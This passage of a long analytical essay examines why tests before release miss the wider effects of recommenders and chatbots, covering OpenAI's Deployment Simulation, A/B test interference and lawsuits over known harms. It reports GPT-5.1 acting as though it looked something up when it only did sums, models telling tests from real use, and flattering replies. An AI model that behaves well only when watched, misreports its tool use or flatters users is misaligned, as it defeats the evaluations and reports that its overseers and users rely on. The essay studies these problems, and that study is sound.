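|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.4 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 45 | 11.25 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 75% | 15 | 11.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A pilot with 1 per cent of drivers would correctly find that users save almost an hour. But if the company expected everyone to save that much, it would be wrong by the full 59.4 minutes. Repeating the pilot for a year would make the estimate more precise but no better as a forecast, because the saving depends on the share of drivers using the system and the pilot tests only one share.

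Further adoption starts to do more harm than good long before the app stops attracting users. Each new user saves 60(1 − *s*) minutes but slows everyone already on the second road, by 60*s* minutes in total. At 75 per cent adoption, a new user saves 15 minutes and adds a total of 45 minutes to the others' journeys. That driver still benefits from joining, and users who compare their journey times with those on the old road will conclude that the app works.

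Real cities have many roads, and an app can spread drivers among them. Most evidence on the effects comes from simulations. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) simulated Salt Lake City and found that drivers who followed the app saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the roads were emptier than usual. According to the paper, the benefits should be larger in heavier traffic, but crowding onto the recommended roads would also matter most then.

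*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) varied the share of drivers who followed such services in Florence, Milan and Rome. For most services, the environmental benefits vanished once adoption reached 60 to 80 per cent, but in Milan, services based on Google Maps and TomTom still cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them. Higher adoption consistently concentrated traffic on fewer routes, but whether this raised emissions depended on which roads the services favoured and how much traffic those roads could take.

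*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) describes a study by Perez-Prada and colleagues in which fuel-saving routes looked beneficial or harmful depending on what was measured. Widespread use of these routes during congestion cut carbon dioxide by 10 per cent and nitrogen oxides by 13 per cent. It also lengthened journeys by 28 per cent and brought 16 per cent more vehicles into the centre, so people's exposure to nitrogen oxides rose by 20 per cent. In other simulations the paper cites, recommending a variety of routes spread traffic more evenly and reduced emissions.

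Mauro and colleagues' own simulation models apps that recommend places to go, such as restaurants and museums. They took records of real visits in New York and Tokyo and kept the type of place each person wanted. The rest of the set-up resembles Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation of shoppers, with a fixed adoption rate and regular retraining, so it includes a feedback loop as well as many people relying on the same system.

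Recommendations made each person's visits more varied but concentrated visits overall on fewer places. To see how both can happen, suppose 100 people each visit only their own local café, until an app persuades them all to split their visits equally among that café and the same three famous ones. Each person now visits four cafés instead of one, but the famous three get 75 per cent of all visits.

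The finding about individuals calls for some caution, since Barlacchi and colleagues largely withdrew a similar one about shoppers. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues also warn in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024) that simulations rely on strong assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects. Field experiments have a different weakness, because drivers without an app share the roads with those who have one and can be affected by it too.

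### Automated systems that react to each other

Even systems that differ from one another can cause trouble together. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its previous close. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that year, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

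According to the regulators, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began rapidly reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

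The selling program sold faster when volume rose, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. If the traders' software tripled the volume by passing the same contracts around, the program would try to sell three times as fast. Each rule was reasonable by itself, since the fund wanted to avoid being too large a part of the market and the traders wanted to avoid holding too many contracts while prices fell. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

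People still dispute the cause. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program ran. The economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but that doesn't establish how much of the crash he caused, since he had used the same tactic on other days without a crash.

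AI agents can also develop a shared preference that none of them shows alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired copies of a language model at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Agents earned points when their choices matched, and could see only the results of their own recent rounds. Groups settled on a common name without central direction. In some cases, a group reliably favoured one name even though a single agent with no history chose each name equally often.

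A slight difference in how agents react to a mismatch could produce this result. Suppose agents choose A or B equally often at first. After a mismatch, those who chose A stick with it 60 per cent of the time, and those who chose B do so 50 per cent of the time. Among the mismatched agents, 55 per cent will choose A in the next round, and the group starts to drift towards A. A developer who tested only the first choice of a single agent would see no bias. The experiment used arbitrary names and rewarded agreement, so it doesn't show how often such biases arise when agents do ordinary work or have conflicting goals.

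## Why tests before release miss these effects

Developers can now predict fairly well how often a new chatbot will misbehave in a single reply. They are much worse at predicting what happens once people adapt to a product or nearly everyone uses it, because most tests before release don't reproduce those changes.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The best evidence that a company can foresee how a model will behave comes from a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

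1. Draw a random sample of messages that people sent to an earlier model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Remove the earlier model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to a list.
4. Have another model check every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast.
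5. After release, run the same checks on real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours, such as writing hateful content, inventing facts or lying about using a tool. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 messages, an error of this size means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

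OpenAI's older method uses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts are useful for checking a known weakness, but OpenAI warns that error rates on them do not represent average use. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation in 13 cases where the frequency of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the older method in 7. In three of its six misses, the older method made no prediction because it had found no extremist content from either model. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older method in 7 of 10.

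Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team made its forecasts before seeing the results. The simulation got all four right, but coin flips would do that one time in 16.

Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of every group of traditional tests they tried. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could pass the traditional tests and misbehave after release.

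The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far. GPT-5.1 had a habit, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", of using its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had looked something up. The team worked out only after release that the simulation would have revealed this beforehand.

### Where the forecasts fail

Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11 in 100,000, would have been a much better guess.

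More generally, the study does not support the hypothesis that the simulation predicts rates better than assuming they will stay the same as last time. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the models, and that the simulation came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison unfairly favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in such cases, and nobody knows in advance which behaviours they will be.

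The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and revised it in April after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had looked at the results by then, so the revision could not have been fitted to them. But a manager deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set. Those forecasts beat the older method on seven of nine comparable behaviours, a difference that could be due to chance.

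Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how web search and other tools respond. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably remove much of the error these differences cause.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, but one slightly rarer than that would still occur almost 5,000 times in every billion messages. To estimate such rates, developers would need the kind of tail forecasting that Jones and colleagues tried on Claude.

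A replay uses messages people have already sent, so even with perfect engineering and unlimited computing power, it can't show them asking a better model harder questions, growing attached to it or learning to get around its refusals. The simulation also stops after one reply. In early trials, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a few more turns are very different from months of use.

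One of the 20 behaviours covered replies that raise concerns about emotional reliance. The simulation predicted that the rate of these replies would fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 in 100,000, but it rose to 32.1. A replay of old conversations would miss this increase if people became more attached to GPT-5.4 or took more personal conversations to it. Technical differences could also explain the error, so the result is at most weak evidence of such a change.

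Behaviour can change even when the model does not. The rate of a typical behaviour on the list varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this, but people's use of ChatGPT also shifts with the seasons, the news and new features.

Researchers outside OpenAI can run a weaker version of the test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with this collection and 1.75 with its own recent data. The forecasts were much worse for behaviours connected with longer tasks and tool use, which are rare in WildChat.

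An examiner can identify each of the 20 behaviours from a single reply. More accurate forecasts of these behaviours would still miss a system-level effect, such as a fall in the number of questions people ask in public. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) presents the simulation as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and says that each has shortcomings.

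Offline tests of recommender systems have the same weakness. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, explains that most researchers judge a recommender on a fixed set of data held out from training, since experiments on real platforms are expensive and outsiders seldom have access. They hope a better score will mean better recommendations after release. But the stored data record how people behaved under an earlier system. An engineer who tested the bedtime reminders on last month's viewing records could not have discovered that the reminders would keep people up.

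### When test groups affect each other

An A/B test can reveal some effects that a replay can't, because people in the test can respond to the new version. One weakness is *interference*, which occurs when giving one person the new version changes outcomes for others. The company then can't compare the groups cleanly.

Suppose a video platform tests a feature that makes some creators' videos more prominent. It gives the feature to a random half of creators, and viewers watch a million videos during the test, the same number they would have watched without it. Creators with the feature get 550,000 views and the others get 450,000, so the company measures a gain of 22 per cent (550,000 ÷ 450,000 = 1.22). It then gives the feature to everyone, and the creators still share a million views. The true gain is zero, because the feature only moved views from one half of the creators to the other during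 the test.

This happens on real platforms. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a new algorithm for promoting videos on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video platform. For eight days in 2024, they randomly divided viewers and creators into three worlds, with about a million videos in total. Viewers could see only videos from their own world. One world ran an ordinary A/B test, in which half of the creators got the new algorithm. The second used the new algorithm for everyone, and the third used the old one for everyone, so comparing those two worlds avoids interference.

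In the ordinary test, videos under the new algorithm received 56 per cent of the exposures instead of 50, which was 27 per cent more than the other videos received. Their audience also differed, by 7 to 9 per cent on average, in characteristics that predict engagement. The researchers then compared the standard estimates with the results from the separate worlds on three measures of engagement that the company keeps confidential.

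| Measure | Ordinary A/B test | Separate worlds |
|---|---|---|
| First | Improvement | No clear effect |
| Second | Improvement | Deterioration |
| Third | Improvement | Improvement |

On the second measure, a statistically significant result would have led the company to adopt the worse algorithm. Separate worlds aren't a perfect standard either, since each contained only a third of the market and an algorithm may work differently with more videos to choose from. They are also impractical for routine use, because a platform that runs hundreds of experiments at once can't split its market for each of them, and viewers in a small world have fewer good videos to watch. Zhan and colleagues developed a statistical correction that came close to the results from the separate worlds, but it requires a detailed model of how the platform allocates exposure.

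Most companies assign viewers rather than creators to the two versions, which avoids competition between creators. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that tests on viewers are relatively easy and common, while tests on producers are hard to design. But the two groups of viewers can still affect each other through the data.

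### Two algorithms that learn from each other

If both versions of a recommender train on the same pool of data during a test, each learns from the other's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They examined an experiment on a large recommender system in which some countries got a new version that promoted recently published material and others kept the old one. Among countries with the old version, engagement with recent material was higher where tastes overlapped more with those in countries with the new version. The old algorithm had apparently learned from the new one's users which recent items were good, which makes the two versions look more alike than they are. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't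 fully rigorous.

Shared data can also make the worse algorithm win a test. Suppose 50 per cent of viewers like video A and 60 per cent like video B. A cautious algorithm always shows whichever video has done better so far. If B's first few viewers dislike it, the algorithm never shows B again. A curious algorithm picks a video at random a tenth of the time, so it soon identifies B as better, but it keeps showing A to 5 per cent of viewers. Over a million views, the totals are as follows.

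| Algorithm | Likes when used alone | Likes in a test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, after bad luck with B | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Curious | 595,000 | 595,000 |

In the test, the cautious algorithm learns from the curious one's data that B is better, and always shows it. The curious algorithm bears the whole cost of experimenting and loses by 5,000 likes. The company then gives everyone the cautious algorithm, nobody experiments any more, and likes can fall to 500,000 the next time a good video starts badly. (The table ignores the short time that each algorithm needs to learn.)

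Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove for several standard algorithms that a test in which the algorithms share data tends to favour the worse one if its flaw is experimenting too little, but still picks the right winner if its flaw is experimenting too much. They suggest gradually moving users to the apparent winner and watching the average result for all users. If that average falls as the winner's share grows, it is a sign that the test picked the wrong algorithm.

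Companies could instead train each version only on its own users' data. But a version tested on a small group would then have little data to learn from and might do badly for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues found in simulations that separating the data this way can reduce the old bias but introduce a new one.

### Effects slower than the test

Some effects take longer to appear than a company is willing to wait. Suppose a new feed immediately raises viewing by 2 per cent but also slowly tires people, which will eventually lower viewing by 5 per cent. If half of the remaining decline happens every ten weeks, only 13 per cent of the total decline will have happened after two weeks. A two-week test will therefore show a gain of about 1.4 per cent, even though the change will eventually cause a net loss of 3 per cent.

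The music service Pandora ran one of the few experiments long enough to measure the difference between short-term and long-term effects. It gave groups among almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). More advertising made people listen less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested.

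Pandora knew what to measure, but other companies may not. The sleep-reminder experiment lasted a week, and researchers found the reminders' effect on late-night viewing eight weeks later only because they kept comparing the groups. Zhan and colleagues leave long-term effects to future work because their test lasted eight days. A company can keep a small group of users on the old version for a year or more, but the results then arrive long after the release. This comparison also misses any change in what creators publish, because both groups see the changed content.

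A/B tests also depend on the company choosing the right measure. In the tests of the GPT-4o update, the company could not tell from users' approval whether an answer was better or just more flattering.

### How predictable are social systems?

Better tests might not remove all of the uncertainty. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) divides the error in any prediction into a part caused by poor data or models, which shrinks as these improve, and a part caused by chance within the system itself, which remains.

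To estimate how large the second part might be, they tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using a lot of information about each post, its author and the author's past success. Their best model explained less than half of the variance in how far posts spread. A newer model might do better, so this result alone can't establish a limit. They therefore also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could know everything. Prediction there could be very accurate in theory, but even a little uncertainty about the quality of each post considerably reduced the maximum accuracy.

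This fits the Music Lab experiment, in which the same song did well in one world and badly in another. Both studies concern the success of one item, however, while designers usually need to predict general tendencies, and should try to even when they can't predict the details. Anyone who works through a rule that favours past clicks can predict that one of two equal videos will often get far ahead, even though nobody can say which. Similarly, Facebook could not have predicted which posts would start quarrels in 2018, but it could have asked what would happen to posts in general when a significant comment earned thirty times as many points as a like.

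### Asking people what could go wrong

Someone has to think of a general tendency before anyone can test for it. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists for *“That's important, but...”* and found that most considered it important to think about the unintended consequences of their research, but few did so in practice. They had no established method for doing so, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

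In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of these statements. They covered familiar concerns, including privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were.

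Future users may think of things that developers don't. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond recommends three exercises. Developers can look up what went wrong with similar products in the AI Incident Database, a public archive. They can change an assumption about their business and see what follows, for example by asking how Facebook would behave if it made its money from subscriptions instead of attention. Or they can ask people who know the field to write scenarios. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) tried this third exercise in *Anticipating Impacts*, asking 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators to imagine what generative AI might do to the news.

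Language models can suggest possible harms in bulk. In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) gave crowd workers and a language model short, incomplete stories about an AI system behaving badly and asked them to fill in who might suffer and how. Together they produced 4,113 possible harms for five uses of AI, and the combined list was more varied than the list from either the people or the model alone.

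These studies measured whether people thought about harm, how varied their ideas were, or whether professionals found the exercise useful. None scored its predictions against what later happened. A long list of harms is also easy to overrate, because a company needs to know which entries are likely. Suppose a tool lists 800 harms for a new product, ten serious harms eventually occur, and nine of them were on the list. The tool found 90 per cent of the serious harms, but a company that had time to investigate only 20 entries, chosen at random, would probably have found none of the nine.

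Looking back for warnings that came true makes people's foresight seem better than it is. Williams and Carroll warned about training on users' ratings five months before the GPT-4o update, but nobody has counted the equally confident warnings about chatbots that did not come true. In a fair test, designers would write down each harm before release, with a probability, a date and a way to measure it, and then publish the results whatever they were. Deployment Simulation comes close to this for 20 behaviours in single replies. Researchers could forecast slower and larger effects the same way, such as how many questions people will ask on a public forum a year after a new model comes out.

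### Which tests can detect which effects

The table lists the five mechanisms against the three main kinds of test. It leaves out foresight exercises, which can suggest any of these effects but have no measured accuracy.

| Mechanism | Fixed questions or stored data | Deployment Simulation | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures multiplied by use | Only failures common enough to turn up in the sample, and only if the questions resemble real use | Yes, down to about one in 200,000 messages | Only if the groups are large and the company records the harm |
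| Loops between a system and its users | No, because users' past behaviour is fixed | No, because users' messages are fixed | Partly, if the test lasts long enough and the two versions don't share training data |
| Changes in what people publish | No | No | Hardly, because producers respond to the rule that most of their audience has |
| AI text returning as data | No | No | No, because both groups read the same web and later models learn from it |
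| Many people relying on one system | Only if testers compare several systems on the same cases | No | Only if the share of people using the system varies between separate places or markets |

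## The argument for assuming unforeseen harm

No standard test covers all five mechanisms, so a company that releases a popular product leaves some of its effects untested. It can treat those effects as harmless until someone finds a problem, or it can assume that some are harmful and prepare for them. The argument for preparing has four premises:

1. Some widely adopted products have done serious harm that their makers did not predict.
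2. The mechanisms that produce such harm are at work in today's recommender systems and chatbots.
3. Companies tend to fix the harms they predict, so the harms that remain are disproportionately ones that nobody predicted.
4. Some of these harms will be costly to reverse by the time anyone notices them.

The conclusion is that companies and regulators should plan as if a widely used product does harm that nobody has named yet.

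This conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. They concern what is likely to happen, but whether to prepare also depends on the burden of preparing. A smoke alarm is worth buying even for a house that will probably never burn, but moving out to avoid a fire is not worth it. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the benefits of preparing outweigh the burdens on average, which will be true of only some preparations.

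### How often popular products surprise their makers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are one of many examples that support the first premise. Manufacturers began selling them as refrigerants around 1930 because, unlike many of the gases they replaced, they neither burned nor poisoned people. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Leaded petrol, which Thomas Midgley developed before he led the development of CFCs, is another common example of unintended harm, but its dangers were apparent early. Factory workers died of lead poisoning soon after production began, and in 1925 doctors warned a government conference in Washington about lead from exhausts.

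A list of examples can't establish how common such surprises are, because people remember the disasters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 widely adopted products did serious unforeseen harm. If a historian writes about 40 of those and 10 of the other 950, 80 per cent of the book's cases will be harmful, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

To get around this problem, researchers need a complete list of products, including those that caused no harm. Medicine has such lists. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked all 222 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32 per cent), a significant safety problem led to a new warning or a withdrawal, typically about four years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, and regulators may already have suspected some of the problems, so 32 per cent overstates the rate of serious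 surprises. Still, all these drugs had passed clinical trials, which are much more demanding than the tests that a feed or chatbot goes through. Drugs also act directly on the body, so the figure can't be applied to software. A comparable figure for AI would require a list of all releases, but incident databases contain only the ones that went wrong.

The second premise has better evidence, at least for some of the mechanisms. Bedtime reminders made people stay up later, users rated flattering answers more highly, and applicants faced the same rejection at many employers. But the same mechanisms can also have good effects or hardly any. The large experiments on Facebook in 2020 changed what people saw without measurably changing their attitudes. The premise therefore gives us reason to expect surprises, but doesn't establish how large they will be or whether they will be bad.

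The third premise depends on how many predicted harms a company actually fixes. Imagine a product with 100 possible harms, of which its makers predict 80. If they fix 90 per cent of those, eight remain, and the 20 that nobody predicted make up 71 per cent of the harms left. If they fix only a quarter, 60 predicted harms remain and the unpredicted share is 25 per cent. In this example, unpredicted harms form the majority only when the company fixes more than three quarters of what it predicts. Fixing more of the known problems raises the unpredicted share while making the product safer, so a high share isn't a bad sign in itself.

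### Harms that companies knew about

Critics of the first and third premises object that many supposedly unforeseen harms were foreseen, or would have been if anyone had looked. In *Unintended by Design*, Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock describe a conversation, a composite of several they have had, with an enthusiast for centrally controlled city traffic. He praises a system that clears the road for ambulances. When a colleague mentions mass surveillance, hacking and the long wait patients face at the hospital, he replies that there are always unintended consequences, even though she has just anticipated these. Parvin and Pollock argue that people in technology now use the phrase for harms that they could anticipate but regard as somebody else's job. They add that designers seem quick to take credit for side effects that turn out well.

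Bowles's *From unintended to unconsidered* supports WIRED magazine's suggestion to call such harms "unconsidered" instead of "unintended". Engineers routinely plan for server load at scale, even though their companies often say that nobody can imagine a product's impact at that scale. The comparison is slightly unfair to designers, because anyone can calculate server load from the number of users, while people's reactions are harder to predict. It is fair for rare failures, though, because anyone can estimate how many will occur by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses.

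The most detailed evidence of what companies knew comes from lawsuits, because courts can make companies hand over internal documents. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes an internal document from Instagram's owner, Meta, stating that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her mental health problems, not whether it was the only cause. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's records, which never listed social media as a factor. Both companies are appealing, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

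The remark about tweens is evidence that Meta wanted young users, but not that it knew Instagram was harming them. A 2020 study called Project Mercury bears more directly on what Meta knew. Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that lawyers for American school districts accuse Meta of ending the project because of these results. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet about them to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. That could be true, since people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have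 run a better study, and the lawyers say it called off further work.

More documents emerged in August 2026, when four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on behalf of a larger group. In a 2021 internal survey of users aged 13 to 15, 27 per cent had witnessed bullying within a single week, 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4 per cent had seen content about self-harm. Both sides quoted a second survey, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The states emphasised the one in five teenagers who felt worse after using the apps, while Meta emphasised the 41 per cent who felt positively. Neither figure measures the apps' effect, because nobody knows how the same teenagers would have felt if they hadn't used the apps. The first survey is more damaging because Meta can't say it was unaware of experiences it had counted.

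The trial also produced evidence of harms that nobody had looked for. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified that the company released many products, including the short-video feature Reels, without first considering safety. In an internal chat from 2023, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were removing safety information about teenagers from material for executives, to reduce the risk of lawsuits. If the employees were right, the company was partly responsible for its executives' ignorance. In court, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company's openness with users, as MLex (2026) reported.

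Lawsuits over what companies knew can encourage such ignorance. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of documenting a harm, and that this evidence would add $500 million to the damages in a later trial. The study's expected cost is $51 million, so a company that considers only its own finances won't commission it. Courts can reduce this incentive by also holding companies liable for harms they should have known about.

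The Oakland judge never ruled on what Meta had known, because the company settled within days. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) puts the settlement at $17 billion, plus about $1 billion for Texas, though the final sum depends on whether rival companies also settle. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing, so the payment is weak evidence about what Meta knew.

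State governments have since begun suing over chatbots. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight coordinated cases. They accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence or suicide. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers, and allege that it rushed from one model to the next without enough testing. They also allege that sycophancy was a deliberate way of making users dependent. Florida had sued in June. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and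 that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the states' claims. Saying that no system can be perfect doesn't answer them, because a company that can't prevent every failure may still have ignored the ones it was told about.

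The states accuse OpenAI of knowing about dangers and also of testing too little to find them. Both could be true, since a company can know that a model flatters people without knowing how the flattery affects someone who talks to it every night. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this description, because its testers sensed a problem that nobody measured.

The objection therefore weakens the third premise. Many of the harms that remain in a product may be ones its makers know about and have left alone because fixing them would reduce engagement. Such a company should fix those harms before it spends money on hypothetical ones, but it still needs to prepare for harms it hasn't foreseen. In the example with 100 harms, the same 20 remain unpredicted however many of the others the company fixes. Bowles also accepts that people who look for future harms won't find them all. A company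 could keep dated records of the warnings it received and what it did about each, so that it can't later use the assumption of unforeseen harm to excuse a harm it knew about.

### Hard to know early, hard to change late

The fourth premise is an old problem in technology policy, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody then knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that law and policy often make the problem worse, because courts usually react to obvious wrongs and legislators often want evidence of harm before they act.

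Suppose that withdrawing a harmful feature costs $1 million on the day of its release, and that this cost doubles every year as people come to rely on it. Withdrawal costs $16 million if researchers take four years to detect the harm, but $4 million if they take two. It would also cost $4 million after four years if the company made the feature easier to remove, so that the cost doubled only every two years. Collingridge had little faith in forecasts, so he preferred this second approach and advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

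Instagram illustrates both sides of the dilemma, because waiting made it harder to change without settling whether it harmed teenagers. It opened in 2010, and Meta agreed only in 2026, after nearly every state had sued, to limit under-18s to two hours a day and block them between midnight and six in the morning. Even then, the company disputed that research had found a clear link between teenagers' use and lower well-being.

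The dilemma applies to software too, even though a company can replace a model overnight. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but replacing a model doesn't undo the effects it has already had. People who switch off X's algorithm still follow the accounts they found through it, and nobody can remove every AI-written page from the web. Withdrawing a product can also do harm. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, some users felt they had lost a friend.

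### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Although nobody can list the unnamed harms, we can sometimes estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 incidents with a chatbot and sorted them into types, such as "invented a legal case" or "claimed to have alerted a human reviewer". If 30 of the incidents are the only ones of their type, about 3 per cent of the next incidents should be of a type that has never appeared before:

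chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ *N*₁/*N* = 30/1,000,

where *N* is the number of incidents and *N*₁ the number of types seen exactly once. This is the *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes.

To see why it works, we can pick one of the 1,000 incidents at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. It will look new compared with the other 999 only if it is the sole example of its type. The chance of picking such an incident is 30 in 1,000. If incidents keep coming from the same source, the next one should have about the same chance of being a new type.

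The estimate is uncertain because it relies on only 30 cases. If another 12 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. A related formula, by Good and George Toulmin, predicts how many new types will appear if the number of incidents doubles. It takes the number of types seen once, subtracts those seen twice, adds those seen three times, and so on. If 30 types were seen once, 12 twice, 6 three times and 3 four times, the formula gives 30 − 12 + 6 − 3 = 21, ignoring more common types, whose contributions roughly cancel out. The company could therefore plan to investigate about 21 new kinds of incident among the next 1,000. The formula soon becomes unreliable beyond a doubling, so the company can't use 1,000 incidents from a small trial to predict the 100,000 that may follow a release to everyone.

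Both formulas assume that incidents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Deployment strains this assumption in several ways:

- **New users and new versions.** If a company adds memory to a chatbot, it makes possible failures that no earlier record could contain, and the estimate will be too low.
- **Clusters of reports.** If a news story prompts 1,000 more people to report a familiar problem, the estimate falls from 30/1,000 to 30/2,000, although the product is no safer.
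- **The choice of types.** If the company files invented court cases and invented drug doses together as "false information", it will have fewer types seen only once and a lower estimate. A manager who wants a reassuring figure can get one by using broad categories.
- **Effects that never become incidents.** Nobody files a report because a friend didn't phone or because a forum received fewer questions.

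The last problem is the most serious here, because system-level effects mostly don't occur as single incidents. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore of little use for predicting feedback loops or effects on the information environment. It also doesn't measure how severe the new types of harm will be. The 3 per cent could include the worst harm the product ever does, or only minor problems like the goblins.

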